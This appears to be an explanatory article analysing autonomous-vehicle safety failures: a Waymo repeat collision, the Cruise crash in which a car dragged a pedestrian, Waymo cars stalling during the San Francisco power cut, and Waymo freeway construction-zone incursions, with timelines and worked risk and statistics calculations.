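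CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car made the same mistake and hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger. Waymo updated the whole fleet between late December 2023 and early January 2024, too late to prevent the second collision. Cars running the same software can repeat a mistake until that software is updated.

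### A collision that the software misread

The Cruise collision mentioned earlier, in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, happened on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her first, and the impact threw her into the path of the car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from the technical review that Cruise commissioned and published:

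| Time from impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 s | The human-driven car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 s | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 8.3 metres per second and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
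| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. At 8.2 metres per second, it needed about 4.9 metres to stop on dry asphalt, which left a little room for the brakes to respond. But the software took half a second to react, and the car travelled more than 4 metres in that time.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled the car over or kept it stopped, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In a collision with a pedestrian, the software inferred the location partly from tracking data recorded just before the impact, when the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to clear the lane, dragging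 her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 metres per second.

A side camera showed her lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The review found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense, so the components worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for this situation.

A mismatch between commanded and actual motion limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's movement, which made the left front wheel spin. This put the car into the degraded mode, which gradually brought it to a stop even though its software still had the wrong explanation. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. It still took five seconds to stop after the wheel began to spin.

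Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff to approve any further movement. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Waiting in a traffic lane is also risky, but the risk would have to be large to justify moving. Suppose the software had estimated a 1% chance that someone was under the car, and moving would seriously injure that person. If waiting a minute carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury from another vehicle, moving would be 100 times as dangerous as waiting.

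Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years. Engineers could easily miss such a fault in road tests, but a growing fleet would probably encounter it again. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car stationary in the October collision.

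AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a different mistake about something a car could no longer see. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. In both cases, the car should have given more weight to evidence from a few seconds earlier.

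### A power cut that affected the whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm a decision before crossing. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

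The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times, or about twice per car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) notes that each stop lasted at least two minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

A moderate rise in requests can cause long delays once it exceeds the staff's capacity. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each check takes a minute, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 800 cars each ask once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. If the cars ask more than twice as often, 30 requests a minute arrive at first and the queue grows. It levels off at about 270 cars because waiting cars make no new requests. Each car then waits about 13 minutes.

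The cars had a rule for dark signals, so a detector for unfamiliar scenes might not have flagged any single intersection. The number of cars that encountered dark signals at once was unusual. Asking for confirmation is a sensible fallback for a single car, but it failed here because hundreds of cars depended on the same small staff.

Stalled cars can also obstruct emergency responders. San Francisco's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the power cut, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. City workers had to move many of the cars themselves. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told the state regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a small number of cases. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

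In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the power cut had also disabled wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help. He also describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free these cars in a particular order, so answering each request separately, in the order it arrives, could leave the jam in place.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks prevented a mistake, and Waymo's account includes no figure for this. California has since added a fallback outside the company's control. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,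 Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must leave an area that officials close to them during an emergency. The order is most useful if officials issue it early, because a car stuck in gridlock can't leave.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to June in the following table, and AutoSpies gives the later incident counts from another recall filing:

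| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
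| 29 June | All 3,871 affected cars have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |

Waymo reported in its amended filing that the return to freeways began on 25 June, but press accounts, such as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), date it to July.

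According to the recall report, some cars in the May incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone, while others may have wrongly given priority to avoiding another hazard. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 100 to entering a construction zone and 20 to passing too close to a slow truck. If it estimates a 90% chance that the cones mark a construction zone, the expected penalty for entering is 90, so the car stays out. If it estimates only a 10% chance, the expected penalty is 10, and the car enters because it failed to recognise the zone. But if the penalty for entering is set at only 15, which is less than the penalty for passing too close to the truck, the car enters even when the estimate is 100%, so better recognition would not prevent the error.

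In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the zones. For the Bay Area, Waymo's "and/or" wording leaves unclear how many of the seven cars failed to recognise the zones and how many gave them the wrong priority. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes could help with the first problem but not the second. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers another recall, states that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

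The June software addressed both causes. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This precaution works like the lower of the two alarm thresholds described earlier.

Restricting freeway driving protected people much sooner than the new software could, because cars that stayed off freeways did not have to get better at recognising construction zones. Waymo imposed the restriction the day after the Bay Area incidents, while the first cars received new software 29 days after the incidents. But Waymo had already restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, until it made operational changes to improve how cars respond to closures. Those changes did not prevent the Bay Area incidents a month later.

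On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated incursions into active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV said in a statement that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrections made after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Its ban on these operations lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

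The autumn incidents show that the June repair covered too few of the situations the cars would meet. They may have had different causes from those in May, so the June software may still have done what its engineers intended. The response was also slower this time. If AutoSpies' dates are right, cars had been entering closed lanes for almost six weeks before the ban, and the last three incidents came four days after the Burlingame one. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 20 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. The company is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel who can take over when the software makes a mistake, so engineers can collect data on construction zones without relying on repaired software.

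Other Waymo repairs have also been slow or possibly incomplete. After the crash at the police-directed intersection, the company took about four months to start installing an update and six months to finish. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing. The report links the fault to software released between August and November 2025, which suggests updates can introduce dangerous behaviour as well as remove it. Federal investigators are examining whether the repair worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the repair.

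These failures involved construction zones, which are common on any large road network. They support a narrower version of the claim that danger concentrates in the adjustment period. Waymo's cars remained vulnerable to a known problem until the company fixed it or kept them away from it. The filings don't show whether the cars were safer before the first incident, because they may have had the same weakness since freeway service began.

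### Low average rates and repeated failures

Waymo has a strong overall safety record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives Waymo's results as 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes.

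The comparison is between the cars' crash rate per mile and an estimated rate for human drivers in comparable conditions. The human rate is uncertain because people do not report every minor crash, while robotaxi companies have to report theirs to federal regulators. City streets and freeways also have different crash rates, so a fair comparison needs the same mix of roads for both. Even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

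Waymo produced the comparison itself, but there is some outside evidence of improvement. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites a newspaper analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

These figures are compatible with repeated failures in construction zones. Waymo says the November incidents on US Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed an injury-crash rate, even though workers could have been in the cars' path. The comparison also ended in June, before the autumn incidents.

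Even if the incursions had caused injuries, the average might not have shown them. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. Driverless cars with an 82% lower rate would have about 194 over the same distance. If they also drove 10,000 miles through freeway construction zones and crashed there at 100 times the human rate, they would have only 4 more crashes, and the overall reduction would still be almost 82%. A passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi might reasonably care most about the average, but a construction worker has good reason to care about the rate in construction zones.

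The failure rate in freeway construction zones is hard to estimate. Waymo says its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). That would be at least 380,000 successful passes over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, against 13 recorded incursions, or about one failure per 29,000 passes. But Waymo's figure is not limited to freeways. If freeway zones accounted for 1% of the passes, the failure rate there would be about 1 in 290.

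The incursions were also far from independent. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days, as one would expect when many cars with the same software encounter similar closures. This makes it harder to show that a repair works. If passes were independent, 3,000 in a row without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if those passes covered only 30 closures, they would be much weaker evidence, because success with one layout of cones is little evidence of how the software will handle another.
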